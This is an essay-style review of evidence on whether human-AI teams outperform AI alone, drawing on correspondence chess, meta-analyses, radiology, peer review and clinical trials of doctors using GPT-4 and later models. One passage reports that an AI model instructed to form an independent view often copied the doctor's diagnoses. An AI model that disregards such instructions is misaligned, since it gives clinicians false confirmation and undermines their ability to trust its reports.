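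In the final he tried something similar against Sergey Osipov. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make Osipov advance one pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw, so he tried another way and drew on move 119. The Spectator Australia reports that he spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one game.

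Edwards told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that winning was still possible because computers "remain miserable planners". He is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he says he used to win by out-researching opponents but neural-network engines have changed everything. He thinks the main hope left for people may be long manoeuvres in locked positions like the one against Osipov, though even there he did not win.

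More computing power might have replaced what Edwards added against Lobanov. Engines save time by dropping moves that look bad early on, and Edwards sent them back to one they had dropped. A faster machine can check more of these moves. Edwards gives some evidence for this by blaming the Russian team's poor result in a recent correspondence Olympiad on sanctions that kept its players from high-performance computers. He also credits his win over Lobanov partly to the same handicap, so even his best example does not isolate the human contribution.

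Wolff Morrow, a leading American correspondence player whom Nastasio interviewed, disagreed in 2018 that hardware was decisive. He was still using a computer from 2008 and said that copying an engine's moves could earn a decent rating but not take a player to the top. He listed candidate moves by piece, played out the engine's suggestions, then made it examine moves it had ignored. But software can take over this sort of work too. In freestyle chess, people often decided which engine to follow when two disagreed. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen points to a system in which a program chooses among up to ten differently trained chess programs, and which played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone.

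### The dispute over the draws

Some players take the draws as proof that people no longer contribute anything. One contributor to *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, noted that the 2024 candidates tournament, one stage below the final, had produced 136 draws and one decisive game. The loser of that game had played a move outside the engine's top five. Another contributor cited a loss in a qualifying event as evidence that a person and an engine together could still be improved on. Someone replied that even a weak engine finds the right move there almost at once, so a person must have overridden the engine.

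Others think the draws hide a human contribution. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, though nobody has proved it, so a team that improves on an engine already good enough to draw still gets half a point. Engine contests have the same problem, so the organisers of TCEC, a leading engine championship, start games from positions chosen to give one side about a 50% chance of winning. According to the Lichess thread, balanced openings no longer show the progress that engines are still making. If the usual starting position hides differences between engines, it could also hide differences between an engine and a team.

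The draws limit how much the finalists can differ in strength. None of the 126 games that ended normally in the 33rd final had a winner. If every game had the same chance of a decisive result, that chance was below about 2.4%, with 95% confidence. Even at that limit, a team that won every decisive game would have an expected score of about 0.512, equivalent to a lead of some eight Elo points. The draws don't show whether the finalists improve on their engines, because they could all be adding the same amount, or nothing.

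A direct test would match the best human-engine teams against an engine with the same hardware and time, starting from unbalanced positions. The finals don't provide this test because no engine officially plays alone in them. A Lichess contributor proposed the easier experiment of entering ICCF events and playing whatever move Stockfish chose after three minutes. He expected to draw every game but knew nobody willing to make the effort.

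The ceiling argument is plausible, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to keep a person in the process. A gain that never changes a result has no value to someone who cares about results, and a person can still lose a game the engine would have drawn by entering a move wrongly or making a bad override. This is what the arithmetic of overrides predicts for a very accurate AI.

### Whether engines overtook teams in 2017

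People often say engines overtook human-engine teams in 2017, but there is no direct evidence for that date. It probably comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish late that year in a match that included no human-engine team. Nastasio made this objection in June 2018 and argued that the centaur, or human-engine team, was still the strongest player on the planet. Morrow was sure that AlphaZero would not beat him at correspondence chess. Neither had games against AlphaZero to support these claims.

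Teams of humans and engines seem to have lost their advantage over engines alone sometime between 2008 and the early 2020s, later in slow games than in fast ones, though no match shows exactly when. In games of a few hours, the best engines were about level with freestyle teams by 2008, according to Regan's error measures. In correspondence chess, Edwards was still beating other teams through his own research in 2017, and in 2023 he wrote that the change had come in the previous two years. In the final that began in 2022, no one won a game by better play.

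### How far chess carries over

Chess suits machines unusually well. Its rules never change, so an engine can learn from millions of games against itself, and every game ends in an exact score. Both players see the whole board, so a person has no private evidence to add, as a house valuer might. Kasparov contrasts chess with poker, where cards are hidden, but notes that computers were improving there too. Hidden cards give a person no advantage over a machine, because neither can see the opponent's hand.

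Chess also differs from medicine in that games can be drawn. A better move doesn't change the result of a game that was already heading for a draw, but finding one more tumour always counts. For these reasons, what happened to centaurs (human-computer teams) is weak evidence about doctors, although people often cite it in debates about them.

In other respects, chess gives people better conditions than most work does. The record runs from 1998 to 2026, and the players are experts who choose their own tools and methods, take days over a move and will spend thousands of hours on a title. Even so, the contribution of the finalists in correspondence chess has become too small to win games. It is hard to attribute this to a lack of training, motivation or a sensible way of working with AI, which is a common objection when experiments find that people make an AI worse.

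## Experiments on people working with AI, across tasks

Unlike the correspondence chess finals, experiments can test whether people still add value, as long as researchers measure the person alone, the AI alone and the team on comparable cases. Most researchers don't measure the AI alone. Those who do have studied tasks as varied as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

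Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The search returned 5,126 papers, and 74 qualified. These papers describe 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several set-ups or used several measures.

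The experiments scored success in different units, such as percentage correct, size of error or a quality rating. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues computed a figure called Hedges' g for each comparison:

g = J × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the average, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. Suppose unaided people average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If people with AI help average 76.4, g is about 0.64. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

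On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the invented test, AI help would add 6.4 points and still leave the team 2.3 points behind the better partner. The second average stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one comparison, experiment or paper is left out.

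Journals may prefer to publish successes, which would make teams look better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this in the comparison with the person alone, but not in the comparison with the better partner. AI may therefore help people less than the estimated 0.64.

### When the AI is the stronger partner

The result depends heavily on who does better alone:

| Stronger partner when working alone | Team against the person alone | Team against the stronger partner |
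|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| AI | 0.74 | −0.54 |

When the person is stronger, the two comparisons are the same, because both measure the team against the person. When the AI is stronger, people gain more from its help but still do much worse than the AI alone. On the invented test, where the person alone scores 70 and the AI alone would score 82.8, the team would score 77.4, a little over halfway between them. This is a rough calculation, because Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the two effects separately.

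In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave its output and the person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to follow it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. In the hotel-review task described earlier, people were less accurate than the AI and made the team less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

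A simpler mechanism would produce much the same pattern. Someone who mostly keeps their own answers but takes some good advice scores moderately higher than they would alone. The team then beats both partners if the person started ahead of the AI, but not if they started far behind it. The person could be equally good at judging advice in both cases.

The bird result also required the person and the AI to make different mistakes. People got 19 of every 100 images wrong, so for the team to reach 90% by choosing between their answers, the AI had to be right on at least nine of those 19.

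### Deciding and creating

About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Teams did worse on these, on average, than the better partner working alone (g = −0.27). About a tenth of the comparisons came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Teams did better on these, with an average g of +0.19, but there were only 34 comparisons and the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

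Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit teams because they contain different kinds of work. A person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then picked one. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval of −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

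Scoring each piece of work separately can also hide a drawback of creating with AI. Heydari describes an experiment in which writers who used AI suggestions produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. That result would suit a publisher who wants one good story, but perhaps not one who wants a varied collection.

### What the average cannot show

The AI systems in these experiments were mostly simpler than current ones. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models, and that many of the systems were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Checking a classifier's label is a different job for an expert from checking a ten-page analysis.

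The results also vary widely. I², the share of the variation between results that sampling chance does not explain, was 97.7%, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or office. Some teams may well have done better than a stronger AI working alone, even though the average team did worse.

Few of the experiments let people leave routine cases to the AI and examine only the doubtful ones, as they could in most workplaces. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, because such tasks have no baselines for comparison. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, not time, cost or the seriousness of mistakes.

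### Generative AI

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This suggested that the loss might be shrinking as AI improved.

A later analysis of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, gives no support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in their first analysis. They did not require every experiment to test the AI alone, so the two rows of results for 2026 rest on very different numbers of comparisons:

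| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 (370 comparisons) | 0.53 (1,955 comparisons) |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 (370 comparisons) | −0.35 (171 comparisons) |

The shortfall persisted when researchers moved from classifiers to generative AI. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that teams are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and removing eight unusual experiments brings the 2026 figure to −0.20.

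The comparison with the better partner comes from 54 experiments and the comparison with the person alone from 451, so only about one experiment in eight tested whether the AI would have done better by itself. The 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways; for example, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone if they expect it to do well.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that teams did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with divided labour may have differed in other respects. They call for experiments that vary the division of labour directly.

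AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and this introduces errors of its own. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. The human checks were small, and Vaccaro and colleagues did them themselves. Because peer review takes time, an analysis restricted to peer-reviewed papers will always trail the newest models.

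Research in health care has found similar results. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Participants in these experiments may have done badly because they had no way to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, by Julian Berger and colleagues, examines this in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten studies told participants the correct answer after each case, and none compared people who got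 this feedback with people who didn't.

Teams did somewhat better on average with feedback (+0.12 against the better partner) than without it (−0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with teams averaging −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. However, the +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

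Feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany mistakes, which may be why explanations alone often don't help people judge an AI's recommendations. Heydari describes experiments in which explanations made people accept more AI recommendations without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Berger and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. In the three studies where they could follow people case by case, participants learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. This raises the team's score towards the AI's, but to exceed the AI's score, people also have to learn when to disagree with it.

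People often get worse feedback at work than an experiment can provide. Berger and colleagues note that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. A radiologist may never find out what happened to a patient, and a manager who rejects a job applicant does not see how that person would have performed.

### How radiologists misweigh advice

Meta-analyses show that teams fall short, but they don't show what goes wrong in people's reasoning. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2023. They hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan. Most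 of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by how closely a reading agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

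To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists assess the same patient with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the prediction as independent evidence although the AI had read the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the errors interact. Suppose disease and no disease start out equally likely, and a faint shadow on the X-ray makes disease three times as likely as not, a probability of 75%. The AI also reports 75%, based on the same shadow. Its report adds no information, so the right answer is still 75%. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent multiplies the odds to nine to one and becomes 90% sure. If the doctor also gives the AI's reading half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, the result is about 84%, which is closer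 to the correct 75%.

In cases like this, giving the AI too little weight partly makes up for counting the shadow twice, so simply telling doctors to trust the AI more could make some of their judgements worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that doctors who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it, but that neglecting the overlap can make them do worse.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found this underweighting, as did Kong and colleagues with quiz questions. Double counting matters more for the doctor than in the quiz, because the doctor and the AI study the same image.

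### Reviewing scholarly papers

In 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared people with recent models at reviewing draft papers, a task that requires expert judgement and has no answer key. They took 134 human reviews of 124 drafts, written for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to review papers before submission to a journal. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to match each one, and asked judges which of the two was better.

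According to Times Higher Education, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used as a judge, chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also averaged higher ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the paper's weaknesses. King said they had expected to find a good case for human reviewing.

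The editors' preference is stronger evidence than the AI judge's, because language models tend to favour text written by language models. But it rests on reviews of at most ten papers, and the study had not yet been peer reviewed. Musgrave, a political scientist who had an AI model review the study, raises the more serious problem that the judges did not see the papers under review, so they could tell which review was better written and seemed more thorough, but not which was right about the paper. The study also did not test whether the judges preferred the AI reviews for their form or their content.

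Musgrave also objects that the judges scored the reviews against a fixed list of criteria. In his view, a good reviewer picks out the few problems that matter most instead of listing every fault.

Papers with planted errors provide a firmer test because the right answers are known. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article in Polish, describes such a study, also not yet peer-reviewed, by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 language models three medical papers that researchers had seeded with errors for a 2008 study. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the weakest found more than half. The 607 human reviewers in the 2008 study found 27%.

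That gap exaggerates the difference between the models and the 2008 reviewers. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one serious enough to justify rejection. The models may also have had an advantage from training on later standards for reporting trials. A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which an editor or author must spend time dismissing.

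Neither study tested a human-AI team, so although they suggest that AI alone is the stronger reviewer by these measures, they don't show whether a human review would add something to an AI one. A pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, offers weak evidence that it might. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, yet 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions, and some respondents may have assumed that people notice more.

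Reviews are a promising place to look for complementarity because they are lists of points, so a second reviewer can add to the list without removing anything, whereas overriding a yes-or-no answer replaces it. A longer list may make it harder for the editor to decide which points matter, however. King and Worthington suggest that journals could drop routine human reviews and have an editor read the paper, the AI review and the author's reply, asking for a human review only when necessary. People would then judge the argument between author and AI instead of repeating the AI's work.

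### Where teams beat the stronger partner

Among the experiments that tested teams, the clearest successes came when the person was better at the task than the AI, as with the bird images. These experiments show that a weaker AI can improve a stronger person's performance. There is less evidence that a weaker person can improve a stronger AI's performance, and it comes mainly from the tentative results for creation tasks, divided labour, and explanations with feedback.

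Each partner in these cases seems to have had something the other lacked, and the team some way of using it. In the bird experiment, the AI could identify some birds that people couldn't, and people were skilled enough to recognise many of its mistakes. Using these different strengths is easier when the person and the AI each do the part of a task they are better at, because nobody has to judge each answer. Feedback helps people learn which part that is. The radiologists had valuable clinical histories that the AI lacked, but they combined them badly with its predictions.

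Another option is to combine human and AI judgements with a statistical rule. The person gives an opinion without seeing the AI's and does not make the final decision. Berger and colleagues write that complementarity is well documented with this method, but the set-ups that Shi and colleagues tried on safety questions did slightly worse on average than always using the better source.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how best to assign X-rays to radiologists, AI, or both, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. The best arrangement gave most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's assessments with their own, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help.

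As the AI improves, an arrangement like this sends fewer cases to people. A better image model would take over X-rays that radiologists now read more accurately than the AI does, but improving the model would not give it the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues explain that practical obstacles and privacy law make patient histories hard to obtain for training.

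## Trials of doctors with AI against AI alone

Since late 2023, several groups of researchers have run trials in which doctors are randomly assigned to work through written medical cases with or without a chatbot. Some researchers also gave the same cases to the chatbot alone, which provides the third score needed to test for complementarity. In most of these trials the doctors and the chatbot read the same text, so the doctors can add only their knowledge and judgement, with no extra information like the patient histories that helped the radiologists in the previous section.

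### Giving doctors GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that prompted several of the later ones. It took place at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model. Fifty American doctors, about half of them fully qualified and the rest still in specialist training, each had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and half also had GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

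For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the estimated difference was 2 points in favor of GPT-4 (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

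GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, with an interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide because GPT-4 answered each of the six cases only three times. Even so, the doctors who could use GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although it scored much higher than they did.

Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting was one cause. They had refined their own prompt for GPT-4 in advance, whereas the doctors had no training in writing prompts. In a common version of this explanation, doctors used the chatbot like a search engine, asking short factual questions instead of giving it the whole case to analyse. They may also have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test any of these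 explanations. All 22 surviving transcripts show that the doctors used the chatbot, so failure to open it was not the problem. Doctors who already used GPT-4 more than once a month seemed to gain more from it, about 5 points, but the interval runs from −7 to 16.

The scoring may have widened the gap between GPT-4 and the doctors. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, and most of the rest rewarded complete lists of findings and next steps. A chatbot writes such lists easily, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out points that seem obvious. But the scoring doesn't explain why doctors with access to GPT-4 failed to use its lists.

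### Decisions about treatment

In a second trial, many of the same researchers tested how well doctors decide what to do for a patient, where there is often no single right answer. Suppose a scan shows an unexpected two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung. The best plan could be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeat scans if the patient does not have long to live. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave five cases of this kind to 92 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. Expert panels had listed many reasonable points for each case, so a score of 40% did not mean a doctor had failed.

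Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and doctors without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about 7 points in favour of doctors with GPT-4 to 9 points in favour of GPT-4 alone. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without it.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists several possible explanations for the contrast with the first trial: the type of task, the information available, the scoring and the way doctors interacted with the model. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 led the unaided group by only about 7 points, compared with 16 in the first trial.

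The scoring should have made it easy for doctors using GPT-4 to beat GPT-4 alone. Graders gave points for good answers and did not deduct any for bad ones, so a doctor who copied GPT-4's answer and added one sensible point would have scored higher than GPT-4. The doctors only matched it, which suggests that they left out some of what GPT-4 offered, added little of their own, or ran short of time. Longer answers also tended to earn more points, and Goh and colleagues warn that GPT-4's help may have raised scores through length alone.

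Doctors using a Google model did less well than the model alone on case puzzles published in the New England Journal of Medicine. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment article in Nature Medicine, summarises the study by McDuff and colleagues. In it, 20 doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each puzzle. Across 302 puzzles, their lists included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time without the model and 51.7% with it. The model alone included it 59.1% of the time, so its help closed about half the gap between the doctors' unaided score and its own.

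### A system designed for joint diagnosis

If doctors gained little from GPT-4 because they used it badly, a better way of working together should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with the same six cases and scoring as the first trial. They did not retrain GPT-4 but wrote detailed instructions for it, and 70 doctors used it in one of two ways:

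- With the AI as second opinion, the doctor first answered the case with ordinary references, then pasted the case and the answer into the chatbot. The AI gave its own analysis and then a synthesis, which set out where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could then revise the answer.
- With the AI as first opinion, the doctor pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The synthesis was available afterwards.

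Doctors using only ordinary references scored 75% on average. They scored 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%.

Neither team score was significantly different from the AI's, but this is weak evidence that the teams were as good. The score for the AI alone is based on 30 answers, five for each case, so the trial could easily have missed a real gap of several points. The AI's score may also be a little too low, because the system offered seven next steps without ranking them and the graders marked the first three.

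Everett and colleagues credit the design for the doctors' gains, because both the doctors with ordinary references and the AI alone scored about the same as in the first trial. But no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison is between two sets of doctors a year apart. The new participants had more experience with chatbots. Everett and colleagues report that only 8% were first-time users of generative AI, against 32% before. The new participants also watched a demonstration of how to paste in the whole case, which alone might have stopped them from using the chatbot as a search engine, so the synthesis may have added little.

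### What the order of opinions changed

The order made no significant difference to the overall score. Doctors who heard the AI's view first scored 3 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. But they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Doctors who heard the AI's view second also improved on those parts, with scores rising in 36% of cases and falling in 8%.

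Order also changed whose judgement was independent. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answer with the case. It was instructed to ignore that answer when forming its own view, but did not always do so. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3% when the AI had.

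A doctor who finds their own diagnoses in the AI's list may take this as confirmation, although the AI partly copied them from the doctor. This is correlation neglect again, but here the overlap comes from the conversation instead of shared evidence. If the AI answers first, the doctor may instead fix on its first suggestion. To keep the two judgements independent at the start, software could have the AI analyse the case in a separate session before it receives the doctor's answer, and the doctor could write that answer before seeing the AI's.

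### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Better design could increase automation bias, because a system that persuades doctors to accept good advice may also persuade them to accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this risk in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had already been trained in AI, which people often propose as a remedy. One group saw recommendations that contained errors, the other saw error-free ones, and nobody had to use the model. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, records that there were 50 participants and that the graders did not know which group each doctor was in. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, which tested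 a nudge meant to make doctors match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

Planting errors in an AI's recommendations isolates the harm that wrong advice does, because training, cases and software are otherwise the same. But the researchers choose how many recommendations to make wrong, while the harm in practice depends on how often the real model is wrong. Working out whether doctors' overrides help overall also requires knowing how often doctors reject correct recommendations. Measuring both rates requires a model's real output.

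*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult kidney cases each. Participants could give up to three diagnoses per case. One group worked without AI. The other answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could change the answer. The correct diagnosis was among those given 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

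The 20-point gap between the doctors with AI and GPT-5 came mostly from doctors rejecting good advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. So these doctors showed almost no automation bias, and would have scored much higher if they had trusted GPT-5 more. The people who answered quiz questions with GPT-4o also rejected good advice.

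The trial also shows how a before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Perhaps they put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. They improved by 32 points after seeing the suggestion, but finished 20 points ahead of the group without AI. Everett and colleagues also measured improvement from doctors' first answers, but those answers were about as good as the ones from doctors without GPT-4 in the first trial.

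*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found more signs of automation bias in a setting closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses throughout. The doctor's three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

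In 51 of the 140 consultations with the assistant, its main suggestion was wrong, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, where doctors could not see it, and there the first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Much of the agreement therefore came from the doctor and the AI making the same mistakes on the same information, rather than from automation bias, and a doctor is unlikely to catch an error that they would have made alone. After adjustment, seeing the suggestion raised the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions by 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the effect might be zero.

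The two trials differ in when doctors saw the AI's advice. Bentegeac and colleagues had doctors commit to an answer first, which may have made them defend it. Cusacovich and colleagues showed suggestions from the start, which gives doctors less reason to defend an answer of their own but makes it easier for wrong suggestions to mislead them. When the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, rejecting its right answers is usually a worse mistake than accepting its wrong ones. This may explain why *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, the 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies mentioned in the previous section, found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

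### Stronger models and a wider gap

While researchers were improving teamwork with GPT-4, newer models moved further ahead of doctors. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that they compared it with two experienced doctors on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Using the same notes, made when each patient arrived, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, while the doctors did so 55% and 50% of the time.

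The model was right in 51 of the 76 cases, the better doctor in 42 and the other doctor in 38. The model's nine-case lead over the better doctor could be partly due to luck. The model also saw only text, whereas a doctor in the department can look at the patient.

Brodeur and colleagues tested the model alone, so their result compares doctors with AI but does not directly measure how well they work together. The model missed about 25 diagnoses, and the overall scores do not show how many of those the doctors got right.

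On written cases in the Nature Medicine article, o1 scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors scored 74%. On treatment decisions, o1 scored 89% and doctors 34%. The doctors' scores equal the medians of the two groups without GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trials, so these are probably the same doctors on the same cases. If so, when doctors using GPT-4 matched GPT-4 alone on treatment decisions, they were matching a model that scored about 44%, half of what o1 later scored. To match o1, doctors would have to accept far more of its advice than the doctors in any of these trials accepted from AI.

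AI does not always outperform people in medicine. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Experiments on other tasks suggest that complementarity is easier to reach where the doctor is still ahead.

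### Rare diseases and experience

AI has an advantage with rare diseases because few doctors have seen many patients with any one of them. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of 40 rare diseases of the bones, joints and muscles. Three leading models, including ChatGPT-5.0, each correctly diagnosed 36 of the 40 (90%). Forty-two Chinese orthopaedic doctors diagnosed all the cases alone, then again the same day after reading one of these models' suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones.

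The study had no control group, so some of the gain could come from a second look at the same cases. The mid-career doctors gained slightly more points, but the senior doctors removed a larger share of their errors, about 60% against 46%. Experienced doctors may be better at recognising a correct suggestion, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and could be chance.

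*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reports that junior clinicians benefit more from AI than senior ones. Cusacovich and colleagues found that weaker doctors also benefited more, but they ranked doctors by their scores without AI. Some at the bottom had been unlucky in those cases and would have done better in others anyway. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference by years of experience, though their trial was too small to rule one out. If juniors do gain more, one reason is that they start further below the AI, which does not make them better at judging its advice.

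### How close teams come to the AI

The trials use different cases and scoring systems, and Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that researchers across 140 studies define success inconsistently. One rough way to compare them is the share of the gap between the doctors alone and the AI alone that the team closes:

(team's score − doctors' score) / (AI's score − doctors' score)

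A share of 100% means that the team matches the AI, so complementarity requires more.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
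| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
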